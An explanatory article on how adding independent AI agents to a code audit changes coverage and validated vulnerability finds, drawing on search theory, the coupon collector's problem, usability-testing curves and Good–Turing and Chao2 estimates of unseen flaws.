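# Adding more independent AI agents to a search: when coverage grows and validated finds do not

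## What does it mean for several agents to search the same target independently?

In an AI code audit, a language model with access to software tools searches a program's source code for mistakes. Some are ordinary bugs, such as a total that comes out wrong. Others are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use. The model works as an agent, which means it takes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. Because an agent is a program, anyone who can run one can run ten on the same code. How much the other nine add depends on how similar the ten are and on what one counts.

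The target is the thing being searched, such as one fixed version of a codebase. A searcher is one agent, or one run of an agent, going through the target. A report is a searcher's claim that there is a flaw at some place in the target. A validator confirms or rejects reports, and can be a test that runs the code, a second model or a person. A validated find is a report of a real flaw that a validator has confirmed. These terms would also fit searches for other hidden things, but most of the data come from software, partly because running the code can often settle whether a flaw is real.

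### One audit run, step by step

The model's harness consists of the prompts, tools, filters and control program that turn a text generator into an auditor. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a fairly simple one that they used at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

In Carlini and colleagues' harness, the model first ranks a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. The harness then gives each agent a different file to focus on, starting with the highest-ranked files. Each agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment with the program and its source code but no internet connection.

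Next the model reads the code and identifies possible bugs. It runs the program to check them, adds debugging code where that helps, and repeats these steps as needed. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) explains that this loop distinguishes an agent from a classifier, which only labels a fixed fragment of code. The run ends with either a statement that there is no bug or a report that includes steps to reproduce the problem.

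This harness then validates the report by giving it to a fresh agent with a prompt to confirm that the bug is real and interesting. This step removes reports that are technically correct but trivial. The most severe remaining bugs go to human reviewers.

"One agent audited the code" can describe very different amounts of searching, depending on the selection step. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months. Given each whole project and a basic prompt, the model GPT-5.6 Luna filed 65 reports across all 20 projects. The paper's own harness split each project into between 5 and 90 groups of files, audited each group in a separate session, and supplied background on the project. With this harness, the same model filed 2,774 reports, and its recall, the share of the 2,457 bugs that it found,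 rose from 0.9% to 7.6%.

### Why two identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each token then becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one. If two runs of an agent draw different words, they can issue different search commands, get back different code, and read different things from then on.

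*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model on a task from Django, a Python web framework. The runs produced the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, they split, and one searched a single file whose path it had assumed, while the other searched a whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place and broke the program, but the second found the right place and solved the task.

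Both runs were at temperature 0, where the software should always take the most probable token. In practice, rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server batches its requests still introduce small differences. Temperature 0 mostly delays the point where runs first differ. For one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56.

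Reruns therefore bring some variety without extra effort. Paina and colleagues found that a second run repeats on average 57% or 63% of what the first one reported, depending on the model. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), several models each scanned the same code five times, with a conventional code scanner's output as the reference list. Of the 158 listed flaws that the models found at least once, 134 turned up in all five scans, whereas 80 of the 161 reports that matched nothing on the list turned up only once. Some of those 80 may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but the variation between runs seems to be mostly among the doubtful reports.

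### Three counts that share a name

People who say that more agents improve "coverage" may mean the number of places examined, the number of distinct reports, or the number of distinct real flaws. These numbers can differ by orders of magnitude. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately in an audit of 14 programs. The audit's harness uses rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to list suspicious places in the code, discards the plainly harmless ones, and sends the rest to a model. For the reports that survive, a last stage tries to trigger the reported flaw in the running program.

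| What Wu and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Places that the model examined | 173,724 |
| Distinct reports | 2,933 |
| Reports that reached a verdict in the last stage | 2,125 |
| Reports with evidence from the running program | 644 |

Of the 2,125, the last stage rejected 1,099 and left 382 supported by a written argument but no runtime evidence. It did not examine the other 808 reports. The 644 are therefore a lower bound on the real flaws among the reports, and the true number is unknown. Wu and colleagues use "coverage" loosely. They write that reruns improve "coverage" when they mean that reruns produce more findings, and they later use "candidate coverage" for the places that reach the model. Here, coverage means the number of distinct reports in the combined list of all searchers.

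Counting distinct reports also requires a rule for deciding when two are the same. Paina and colleagues treat two reports as the same if repairing the root cause of either would also repair the other. Wu and colleagues match reports by location in the code. This once merged five separate WordPress reports into a single record because they shared a file and a line, though the published total counts them separately. Duplicates can also be counted as separate findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary to its public tally of vulnerabilities, defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before review. It also explains that three of the totals went down in November 2026 because many findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings.

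On that tally, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates as of November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. We can't assume the same rate for the rest, because the program prioritizes the findings that look most severe, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample. Many of the others may never be reviewed. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) reports that discovery is now easy to run in parallel and that the bottleneck is verification, triage and patching.

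The count also depends on the validator. Precision is the share of reports that are real flaws. In the study by Paina and colleagues, no model's precision exceeded 8.1% when a flaw counted as real only if the maintainers fixed it within 18 months, but precision was about 85% when the test was whether a panel of other models could confirm the flaw.

### Two measures of success

An audit can aim for as many validated finds as possible, or for at least one. The second aim makes sense when a single flaw is enough to decide a question, such as whether a program is safe to release. Many benchmarks are also scored this way.

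David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, built 20 small programs with one known vulnerability in each. In one set-up, three workers audit the same program without communicating, and the harness keeps the best of the three results. This gave a validated find in 64.2% of runs, compared with 50.8% for a single agent. A looser score, which also counts runs in which the agents named the right type of vulnerability but could not demonstrate it, was 74.2% for the three workers and 59.2% for the single agent.

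Because each program holds only one target vulnerability, these percentages cannot show whether three workers find more flaws than one worker does. Suppose a codebase has forty flaws and three workers all find the same easy one. They have succeeded at finding at least one flaw, but they have only one validated find between them. Tests of coding agents often use a similar measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent scored 34.4% with one attempt and 52.9% with five.

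### Separate rooms, one textbook

Searchers are uncoordinated if they neither communicate nor divide the work. David and Gervais's three workers fit this definition, but Carlini and colleagues' agents do not quite fit it, because the harness gives each agent a different file so that they will not find the same bug hundreds of times.

Statistical independence is a stronger condition. It means that knowing whether one searcher succeeded doesn't help predict whether another did. Imagine two auditors who never speak and who check the same program, which has 100 flaws. Both learned the trade from the same textbook, which covers 30 of the flaws, and each auditor finds exactly those 30. They are uncoordinated, but anyone who has seen the first auditor's list knows what is on the second's, and the combined list has 30 flaws. If their successes had been independent, the second auditor would on average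 have found 30% of the 70 flaws that the first one missed, which is 21 more, for a total of 51.

Copies of a language model have the same training, so they may well share its gaps. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike they act. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In another, agents with no guidance on subject matter gave their first short story the same title in several separate runs.

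Even within a single run, a model's verdicts can fail to be independent. Wu and colleagues had their model judge suspicious places in small batches, each from one source file. Over ten scans of one program, the verdicts that changed from scan to scan tended to change together within a batch (a correlation of 0.71), with practically no correlation between batches, so each batch behaved to some extent like a single decision.

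### The chance that at least one searcher finds a flaw

If searchers *are* independent, the arithmetic is short. Take one particular flaw and let p be its detection probability, the chance that one run of a searcher reports it. That searcher misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. Two independent searchers both miss it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one of them has found it, so

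chance that at least one finds the flaw = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a flaw with p = 0.3:

| Searchers (k) | All miss | At least one finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 34% | 66% |
| 10 | 3% | 97% |

The formula assumes that every searcher has the same p and that the searchers are independent. Unequal chances are easy to handle by multiplying the searchers' separate chances of missing. If one has a 30% chance of success and another 10%, both miss with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so at least one succeeds with probability 37%. Dependence is harder to handle, because the multiplication is no longer valid and the answer depends on how often the searchers fail together. For the two auditors with one textbook, the formula with p = 0.3 and k = 2 gives 51%, but the true chance is 30%.

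The formula also predicts too much success in real data when p is an average success rate, because an average mixes easy cases with hopeless ones. David and Gervais's single agent succeeds 50.8% of the time, so the formula predicts 88% for k = 3, but their three workers reached 64.2%. For the agent with a pass@1 of 34.4%, the formula predicts 88% for five attempts, but the actual rate was 52.9%. David and Gervais tested each of their 20 programs with and without access to the source code, making 40 cases. In 11 of these, none of 15 runs produced a validated find, whatever the model or set-up. Extra searchers of the kinds they tried would probably add few validated finds in those cases.

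The formula gives only the chance that at least one searcher reports a particular flaw. Someone paying for an eleventh searcher also needs to know which counts will rise: places examined, distinct reports, real flaws among those reports, or validated finds.

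## How much faster do several searchers find one hidden item?

In the simplest version of the problem, there is one hidden item, and the goal is to calculate how soon any searcher finds it. A codebase with many flaws needs a different calculation. Theorists put the item in one of a row of closed boxes. At each step every searcher opens one box, and the search ends when anyone opens the right one. In an audit, a box could be a source file. The model assumes that all boxes take equally long to open, that moving between them takes no time, and that a searcher who opens the right box always recognises the item. The last assumption fits an audit badly, since an agent can read a flawed file and miss the flaw, but it keeps the first calculations short.

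The speed-up of a group is the time that one searcher would need, divided by the time that the group needs.

### A hundred boxes and ten searchers

Suppose an item is equally likely to be in any of 100 boxes. One searcher who opens a new box at each step is equally likely to find the item at any step from 1 to 100, so the search takes 50.5 steps on average. If ten searchers divide the boxes and take ten each, one of them finds the item between step 1 and step 10, after 5.5 steps on average.

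Now suppose that the ten don't communicate, and that each opens all 100 boxes in a random order of its own. After t steps, one searcher has opened t of the 100 boxes and has missed the item with probability 1 − t/100. The ten orders are independent, so all ten have missed it with probability (1 − t/100)^10. To get from these probabilities to an average time, count the steps one by one. The group always takes the first step. It takes the second only if all ten missed at the first, the third only if all ten have missed after two, and so on. The average number of steps is therefore the sum of the probabilities that the item is still missing:

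average time = sum of (1 − t/100)^10 for t = 0, 1, …, 99 ≈ 9.6.

The sum begins 1 + 0.904 + 0.817 + 0.737, and by t = 20 the terms have fallen to about 0.11.

Ten uncoordinated searchers could also all follow the same fixed order. They would then open the same box at every step and need 50.5 steps on average, the same as one searcher. Ten searchers with random orders communicate no more than these do but need only 9.6 steps, so the whole difference comes from their independent random choices.

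| Who searches | Average steps | Speed-up | Boxes opened in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One searcher | 50.5 | 1 | 50.5 |
| Ten who divide the boxes | 5.5 | 9.2 | 55 |
| Ten, each in its own random order | 9.6 | 5.3 | 96 |
| Ten, all in the same order | 50.5 | 1 | 505 |

The last column matters to anyone who pays for each box. The random-order group finishes about five times faster than the lone searcher but opens nearly twice as many boxes, because its members often open boxes that others have already opened.

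Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, work out the general case of k searchers and M equally likely boxes. Searchers who each open the boxes in their own random order take about M/(k + 1) steps, while searchers who divide the boxes among themselves take about M/(2k), so a large group takes roughly twice as long without coordination. They also prove that no other uncoordinated method beats random orders in this case. Even searchers with no memory, who pick at random from all the boxes at every step and may reopen old ones, do nearly as well in a group. With 100 boxes, ten such searchers need about 10.5 steps, compared with 100 for one alone.

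### When some boxes come first

Searchers usually have some idea of where to begin, such as the file ranking in Carlini and colleagues' harness. With ranked boxes, a lone searcher starts at the top and reaches box x at step x. In a group that cannot communicate, every member has good reason to start with box 1 and work down, but if they all do, the group is no faster than one searcher.

Pierre Fraigniaud, Amos Korman and Yoav Rodeh studied this problem in 2016 for an endless row of boxes and an adversary who hides the item wherever the method does worst. The speed-up for box x is then x divided by the average time the group needs to reach it. Near the front the adversary can always deny the group any gain (nobody can open box 1 before step 1), so they measured the speed-up for boxes far down the row. The best that k uncoordinated searchers can achieve there is

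speed-up = (k/4)(1 + 1/k)².

Without coordination, two searchers get a speed-up of only 9/8 and three get 4/3, according to the summary of the result in *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018). For a large group of k searchers, the speed-up approaches k/4, a quarter of what a coordinated group gets.

To achieve this, each searcher in round i opens two random boxes that it has not yet opened among the first i × (k + 1). Ten searchers would each open two of the first 11 boxes, then two more from the first 22, then two more from the first 33. If the item is in box 1,100, it comes within range in round 100, at about step 200. Each searcher then has a small chance of finding it in each round, and the group takes about another 160 steps on average. The total is about 360 steps, compared with 1,100 for a lone searcher, a speed-up of about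 three.

To show that no method does better, the proof represents every possible method as a matrix, a table of numbers with a row for each box and a column for each step. The entry N(x, t) is the chance that one searcher has *not* opened box x by step t. Because the searchers choose independently, the chance that all k of them have missed box x by then is N(x, t)^k. Adding these values along a row gives the average time to find an item in that box, as in the example with 100 boxes. A searcher opens at most t boxes in t steps, so the chances of having opened each box, 1 − N(x, t), add up to at most t in column t.

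The remaining problem is to choose, for each column, how a searcher should spread its t openings over the boxes to minimize the sum of N(x, t)^k, weighted by the importance of each box. Because of the power k, spreading the openings can make this sum smaller. Take two equally important boxes and two searchers with one step each. If both always open box 1, the chances that both miss are 0 for box 1 and 1 for box 2, for a sum of 1. If each tosses a coin to choose a box, the chances are 1/4 and 1/4, for a sum of 1/2. A lemma gives the best spread for any set of weights. Solving the columns one at a time yields a limit that no method can beat, and the simple method reaches that limit for boxes far enough down the row.

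Korman and Rodeh's paper on known probabilities illustrates the trade-off with two searchers and three boxes, which hold the item with probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In the best uncoordinated method, each searcher opens box 1 first with probability 0.6 and box 2 first with probability 0.4, although a searcher working alone should always start with box 1. At the second step, each searcher opens box 3 with probability 5/11, and otherwise opens whichever of the first two boxes it skipped. Applying the sum of N(x, t)² to this method gives an average of 1.46 steps. Two searchers who both go through the boxes from likeliest to least likely need an average of 1.67 steps, the same as one searcher alone, and two who coordinate need 1.17.

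### Less hostile hiding places

An adversary is a severe test. Korman and Rodeh also solved the version in which the item is equally likely to be in any one of a large, finite number of ranked boxes. The best speed-up rises to

speed-up = k(k + 1)/(3k − 1).

In their method, each searcher opens, at step i, a random box it hasn't opened among the first i × k. Once that range covers the whole row, the searcher opens any box it hasn't tried. The end of the range moves along the row as fast as a coordinated group would, but the searchers leave gaps behind it and fill them in later.

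The calculation also explains why a large uncoordinated group ends up three times slower than a coordinated one. As a fraction of the time a lone searcher would take to reach the same box, the delay averages 1/k before the box comes into range, nearly 1/k while the range is still growing, and nearly 1/k in the final stretch, when the searchers are choosing from the entire row. The total is about 3/k, compared with about 1/k for a coordinated group.

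| Searchers (k) | Adversary hides the item | Item placed at random | Full coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 3.79 | 10 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 33.8 | 100 |

Ten searchers have a speed-up of only 3.79 here, compared with 5.3 in the example with 100 boxes, because the two measures treat delays differently. In both cases the item is equally likely to be in any box. This measure compares each delay with the box's rank, so reaching box 1 at step 10 is a tenfold loss, while reaching box 91 at step 100 is a loss of only a tenth. The earlier average treats these two nine-step delays as equal. The appropriate measure depends on whether the ranking expresses urgency or is just a convenient order.

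When the ranking expresses likelihood, as it often does, the right measure is the plain average time. Korman and Rodeh prove a guarantee for searchers who know which boxes are likelier but not by how much. If the best coordinated group of k searchers needs T steps on average, an uncoordinated group of the same size can average at most 10 + 4(1 − 1/(k + 1))² T steps. For ten searchers this is 10 + 3.3T. The fixed ten steps make the guarantee weak when the item is probably near the front of the ranking, but they hardly matter in a long search.

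Searchers who know the exact probabilities can do better. Korman and Rodeh give an optimal method for that case, and the three-box method is an example of it. How much longer the searchers take than a coordinated group depends on how unevenly the probability is spread across the boxes. When all boxes are equally likely, a large group takes about twice as long as a coordinated one. When the probability of box x is proportional to 1/x^b, with b between 0 and 1, it takes about 2 + b times as long. In these cases the ratio does not keep growing with the size of the group, so doubling an uncoordinated group still makes it about twice as fast, provided that its members choose independently.

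### Why anyone would give up coordination

Dividing the boxes is faster in every one of these comparisons, but, as Korman and Rodeh argue, it depends on every searcher finishing its share. If one of the ten searchers in the first example crashes at the start, ten boxes stay closed, and the group has a 10% chance of never finding the item unless something detects the crash and reassigns the work. If one of the ten random-order searchers crashes, the other nine still open every box eventually, and the average time to find the item rises from 9.6 steps to 10.5.

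An extra searcher never slows an uncoordinated group down, so a planner who expects up to f of k searchers to crash can use the method designed for k − f searchers, and the group will search at least as fast as k − f searchers would. A coordinated group could not guarantee a faster search in the worst case, because it would also have only k − f working searchers.

Dividing the boxes also requires the searchers to agree on how the boxes are numbered. Suppose two searchers list the same files in different orders, and one takes the odd places on its list while the other takes the even places on its own. Neither reads a file that is in an even place on the first list and an odd place on the second. If the two orders are unrelated, the searchers miss about a quarter of the files. If each searcher instead opens boxes in random order, the numbering makes no difference. Ranked methods need a ranking,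 but searchers who disagree about it only open some boxes later than they should, without leaving any out.

All this assumes that each searcher makes its own random choices. An AI agent instead chooses its next file according to what its training and prompt make likely. If ten copies all start with the file that parses data from the internet and then go to the same second file, they resemble the group with one fixed order, even though nobody planned it.

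### When a searcher can open the right box and miss

So far, a searcher who opens the right box has always found the item. The founders of search theory could not assume this, because they were hunting submarines and a lookout could pass close to one without seeing it. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces the field to the mathematician B. O. Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which had many of the basic concepts in place by the spring of 1942. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, examines how likely a searcher is to detect a target under given conditions of contact.

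Koopman's best-known result concerns a searcher who wanders at random. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, derives it in a few steps:

1. An object lies somewhere in an area of size A. A searcher travels a path of length L and sees everything within a strip of width W along it.
2. Cut the path into n equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so the chance that it misses the object is 1 − WL/(nA).
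3. If the pieces lie independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − WL/(nA))^n.
4. As n grows, this approaches e^(−WL/A), where e is about 2.718.

Writing C for WL/A, the area swept divided by the area to be searched, gives

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−C).

Search manuals call C "coverage", which is another sense of the word. At C = 1, a random searcher has swept an area equal in size to the whole search area, but has swept some places more than once and missed others, so the chance of detection is 63%. A perfect sweep in parallel lines would reach 100% with the same effort. Doubling the effort to C = 2 raises the random searcher's chance to 86%.

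Searching the boxes gives almost the same result. When ten random-order searchers have opened ten boxes each, they have made 100 openings in total, equal to the number of boxes. Their chance of having found the item is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, slightly above Koopman's figure because no searcher reopens its own boxes.

So far, the sensor has detected everything within a strip of width W and nothing outside it. The Coast Guard's guide also considers weaker sensors, which cover a wider strip but detect an object in it only some of the time. For these, W is the effective width, which is the actual width multiplied by the chance of detection. At C = 1, a search in neat parallel lines has a 75% chance of finding the object if the sensor detects half of what it passes, and a 68% chance if it detects a quarter. A random search has a 63% chance with any of these sensors. An orderly search therefore gains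 less over a random one when the sensor is weaker.

The same thing happens with the 100 boxes. Suppose that a searcher who opens the right box notices the item only with some probability, that each look is independent of all earlier ones, and that searchers start over when they have been through their boxes. Some arithmetic then gives these average times:

| Chance that one look reveals the item | One searcher | Ten, boxes divided | Ten, own random orders | Ten, same order |
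|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.5 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 50.5 |
| 50% | 150.5 | 15.5 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| 10% | 950.5 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 104.0 |

When a look succeeds one time in ten, the advantage of dividing the boxes nearly disappears. Ten searchers in lockstep (last column) were no faster than one when every look was certain to succeed, but now they are about nine times as fast, because each box needs many looks and they give it ten at a time.

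This is a reason to run several agents over the same files. If an agent that reads a file spots the flaw only one time in ten, a second reading is about as likely to find it as the first. But the table assumes the looks are independent. If all ten searchers miss the item for the same reason, ten looks at a box are no more likely to find it than one, and the times in the last column go back to those for a single searcher.

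### The same item, sooner

A speed-up of ten means that a group finds an item in a tenth of the time one searcher would take. In the box model, a lone searcher also always finds the item eventually, so adding searchers only saves time.

In practice, searches stop when the time or money runs out, so speed affects what gets found. If everyone has to stop after ten steps in the original example, one searcher has a 10% chance of having found the item, ten searching in their own random orders have a 65% chance, and ten who divided the boxes are certain to have found it. The 65% comes from 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 0.1 and k = 10. Much of what people see as the greater thoroughness of a group may come from this difference in speed. A fair test would compare ten short runs with one run ten times as long, or with one agent that starts over ten times.

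More time and more searchers do not help if the chance of noticing the item is zero. The U.S. Coast Guard guide defines the probability of success as the chance that the object is in the area searched multiplied by the chance of detecting it if it is there, so if either is zero, the probability of success is zero. Detection includes recognizing the object. In the guide's example, the International Ice Patrol plotted icebergs with an airborne radar that also registered ships, and the operators had to work out each object's course and speed to tell the two apart. A searcher who registers the object but mistakes it for something else has not found it. An agent can miss a flaw in the same way, by reading the faulty line and judging it correct.

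When every run fails, it is hard to tell whether no searcher can recognise the item or it is merely difficult to find. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 15 independent runs will all miss it about one time in five, so some of the 11 cases in which all of David and Gervais's runs failed may have needed only more attempts. Under the Coast Guard's guide, rescue planners should go back over the evidence when the calculated chance of success has become high but searchers have found nothing, because they may be looking in the wrong place.

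## How does the number of distinct findings grow as searchers are added?

When a target has many flaws, searchers can spend much of their effort rediscovering flaws already on the combined list. The simplest model of this is the coupon collector's problem. A collector buys packets that each contain one of n different coupons, all equally likely, and wants to know how many packets it will take to complete the set.

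The first packet always brings a new coupon. Once the collector has j of the n coupons, the next packet holds a new one with probability (n − j)/n, so the wait for a new coupon averages n/(n − j) packets. The waits add up to

average number of packets = n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

Collecting all 50 coupons takes about 225 packets on average. The first 25 coupons take about 34 packets, and the last five take about 114, roughly half the total.

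### Flaws instead of coupons

An audit differs from coupon collecting in two ways. One run can report several flaws at once, and some flaws are much easier to find than others. So let each flaw i have its own detection probability, p_i. As before, at least one of k independent runs finds flaw i with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Adding these chances over all the flaws gives the average length of the combined list:

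expected number of distinct flaws after k runs = sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

Ecologists use the same formula for the number of species found in repeated surveys of one place, as Chao and Colwell explain in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (2017). The formula requires the runs to be independent and each p_i to be the same in every run. The flaws needn't be independent. If a run tends to find either all three flaws in some file or none of them, the number found varies more from run to run, but the average is the same. For now, assume also that every report describes a real flaw, so that coverage equals the number of real flaws found.

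One more run adds flaw i to the list if the first k runs missed it and the new run finds it. The chance of that is p_i(1 − p_i)^k, so

expected gain from one more run = sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^k.

Each further run multiplies flaw i's term in this sum by 1 − p_i, which is less than 1 for any flaw that a run can find. The gain therefore shrinks on average with each run, whatever the probabilities are, though a lucky sixth run can still add more than the fifth did.

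In a hypothetical target with ten flaws, four are easy (p = 0.5), three are medium (p = 0.1) and three are hard (p = 0.01).

| Runs (k) | Easy, of 4 | Medium, of 3 | Hard, of 3 | All ten | Gain from the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 5.3 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 6.2 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 7.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.90 | 8.9 | 0.01 |

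Five runs find more than half of the flaws, and the next 95 add fewer than four. Later runs are just as effective as earlier ones, but they add less because the easy flaws run out. If a hard flaw has not yet been found, the next run has the same 1% chance of finding it as the first run had. The chance of finding a particular hard flaw therefore shows little sign of diminishing returns for a long time, rising from 9.6% with ten runs to 18% with twenty.

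### The trouble with an average

Replacing all these probabilities with their average overstates how many flaws the runs will find, though the average is much easier to estimate. In the example, the average is 0.233. If all ten flaws had this detection probability, five runs would find 7.3 of them and ten runs would find 9.3, but the true figures are 5.3 and 6.2. Someone who relied on the average would plan nine runs to find nine flaws, when it would take 110.

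When p varies between flaws, using the average p always underestimates how many flaws stay hidden after two or more runs. Suppose there are two flaws, with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and two runs. Both runs miss the first flaw with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.81, so on average 0.82 flaws stay hidden. If both flaws had the average p of 0.5, only 0.5 would stay hidden. The difference arises because a second run mostly finds the easy flaw again, which the average doesn't reflect.

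Usability researchers had a long dispute over this formula. They watch people try out a program and note the problems that users run into, or they ask evaluators to inspect the interface. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the single-average curve to 11 such studies, five with users and six with evaluators. They wrote it as

problems found by i people = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i),

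where N is the total number of problems and λ is the chance that one person finds an average problem. The mean value of λ was 0.31, and the curve fitted most of the studies very well for up to 15 people.

The number of distinct problems found depends on how the sightings divide among the problems, as well as on the total number of sightings. Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but they argued that a single curve would still work because independent streams of random events combine into one stream whose rate is the sum of their rates. That rule applies to total sightings, including repeats, but it doesn't justify using a single curve for distinct problems.

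A curve that fits the first few people well can also give a bad estimate of the total. Nielsen and Landauer give a quick way to estimate λ and the total, N, from two people. They estimate λ as 2 minus the ratio of Found(2) to Found(1), and N as Found(1) divided by λ. In the ten-flaw example, one run finds 2.33 flaws on average and two find 3.63. This gives λ = 0.44 and a total of 5.3 flaws, about half the true number. Nielsen and Landauer found that their fitted curves slightly underestimated the total for most of the interfaces, and recommended basing estimates on more than two or three people.

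Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, used the curve to advise teams on how to spend a testing budget. With λ = 0.31, five users find about 85% of the problems and 15 find nearly all of them. He recommended that a team with the budget for 15 users run three tests with five users each and improve the design after each test. He restricted the formula to users who would use the site in fairly similar ways.

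Many people remembered only that five users find 85% of the problems, and later tests showed how unreliable those figures were. In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. So even where the average is right, a team that runs one small test may find far fewer problems than the average suggests.

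The average can also be wrong for the target. Center Centre's *Eight is Not Enough*, an article about tests of an online music site, reports that the first five users found only 35% of the problems. The testers estimated that the site had more than 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 tests. If all problems were equally easy to find, a λ of about 0.08 would give 35% after five users and leave less than one of 600 problems unfound after 90. If some were harder to find, even 90 tests might be too few.

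λ also depends on the searcher. When three groups of evaluators in Nielsen and Landauer's data inspected the same telephone banking system, the fitted λ was 0.21 for people without special training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. There is no reason to expect 0.31, or five, to apply to a software audit by AI agents.

### Estimating what no run has found

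The formulas so far need the detection probabilities, which nobody knows in a real audit, where the auditor has only the lists from the runs. Ecologists face the same problem. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would bring. Eriksson (2026) tells this story in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* and separates two questions that people often confuse: how much one *could* discover in total, and how much one *will* discover with a given amount of further effort.

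A simple estimate for the next run comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on such problems while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It uses singletons, which are the items that exactly one run has reported. If Q1 is the number of singletons after k runs, then

expected number of new items in the next run ≈ Q1/k.

To see why, imagine shuffling the k finished runs into a random order. The last run adds only its singletons, because every other item on its list is also on an earlier list. Each run is equally likely to be last, so the last run adds Q1/k new items on average. The next run will add slightly less, because one more run comes before it. In the ten-flaw example, the expected value of Q1/k after ten runs is 0.15, and the true gain from the eleventh run is 0.13.

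To estimate the total, one also needs the doubletons, the items that exactly two runs have reported. Let Q2 be their number. The estimate, which ecologists call Chao2 after the statistician Anne Chao, is

total ≈ items found so far + ((k − 1)/k) × Q1²/(2 × Q2).

Chao and Colwell derive it from the Good–Turing estimate, in steps that also explain why it is a lower bound:

1. If the next run should bring Q1/k new items, then the detection probabilities of all the unseen items add up to about Q1/k.
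2. By the same shuffling argument, the last run turns about 2 × Q2/k singletons into doubletons. Dividing by the number of singletons gives the average detection probability of a singleton. A more exact calculation puts it at 2 × Q2/((k − 1) × Q1).
3. Items that no run has found should on average be at least as hard to find as items that one run has found.
4. Dividing the sum in step 1 by the average in step 2 gives a number of unseen items. If the unseen items are harder than the singletons, their true average is smaller than the one in step 2, and there must be more of them.

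Chao's original 1987 proof uses a standard inequality about sums of squares and doesn't need step 3. In that proof, the bound is exact only when all items are equally easy to find. Chao and Colwell show that the bound is still nearly exact if the rare items are about equally hard to find, no matter how much the common ones differ.

Suppose ten runs have found 20 flaws between them, including eight singletons and four doubletons. The next run should add about 8/10 = 0.8 flaws. The estimated number of unseen flaws is 0.9 × 64/8 = 7.2, so the target probably has at least 27. A related formula projects several runs ahead:

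new items in the next m runs ≈ U × (1 − (1 − Q1/(k × U + Q1))^m),

where U is the estimated number of unseen items. Here the fraction inside the brackets is 8/80 = 0.1, and ten more runs should find about 4.7 of the missing flaws. The formula treats all the unseen flaws as equally hard, so it becomes less reliable the further ahead it looks.

The ten-flaw target shows how low the bound can be. With the expected counts, the Chao2 formula gives an estimated total of 7.5 after ten runs, 8.1 after twenty and 10.0 after a hundred. After ten runs, most of the singletons are medium flaws, so the estimate is calculated as if the hard flaws were medium too. After a hundred runs, only hard flaws are left, all with the same p, and the estimate is almost exact.

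In Nielsen and Landauer's data, fifteen users of an office program found 145 problems, 76 of which were found by only one user. The fitted curve matches these 15 users' results almost perfectly. It puts the total at 166 problems and predicts about three new ones from a sixteenth user, while the Good–Turing estimate for that user is about five (76/15). The Chao2 estimate of the total is at least 184, the value it would take if each of the other 69 problems had been found by exactly two users.

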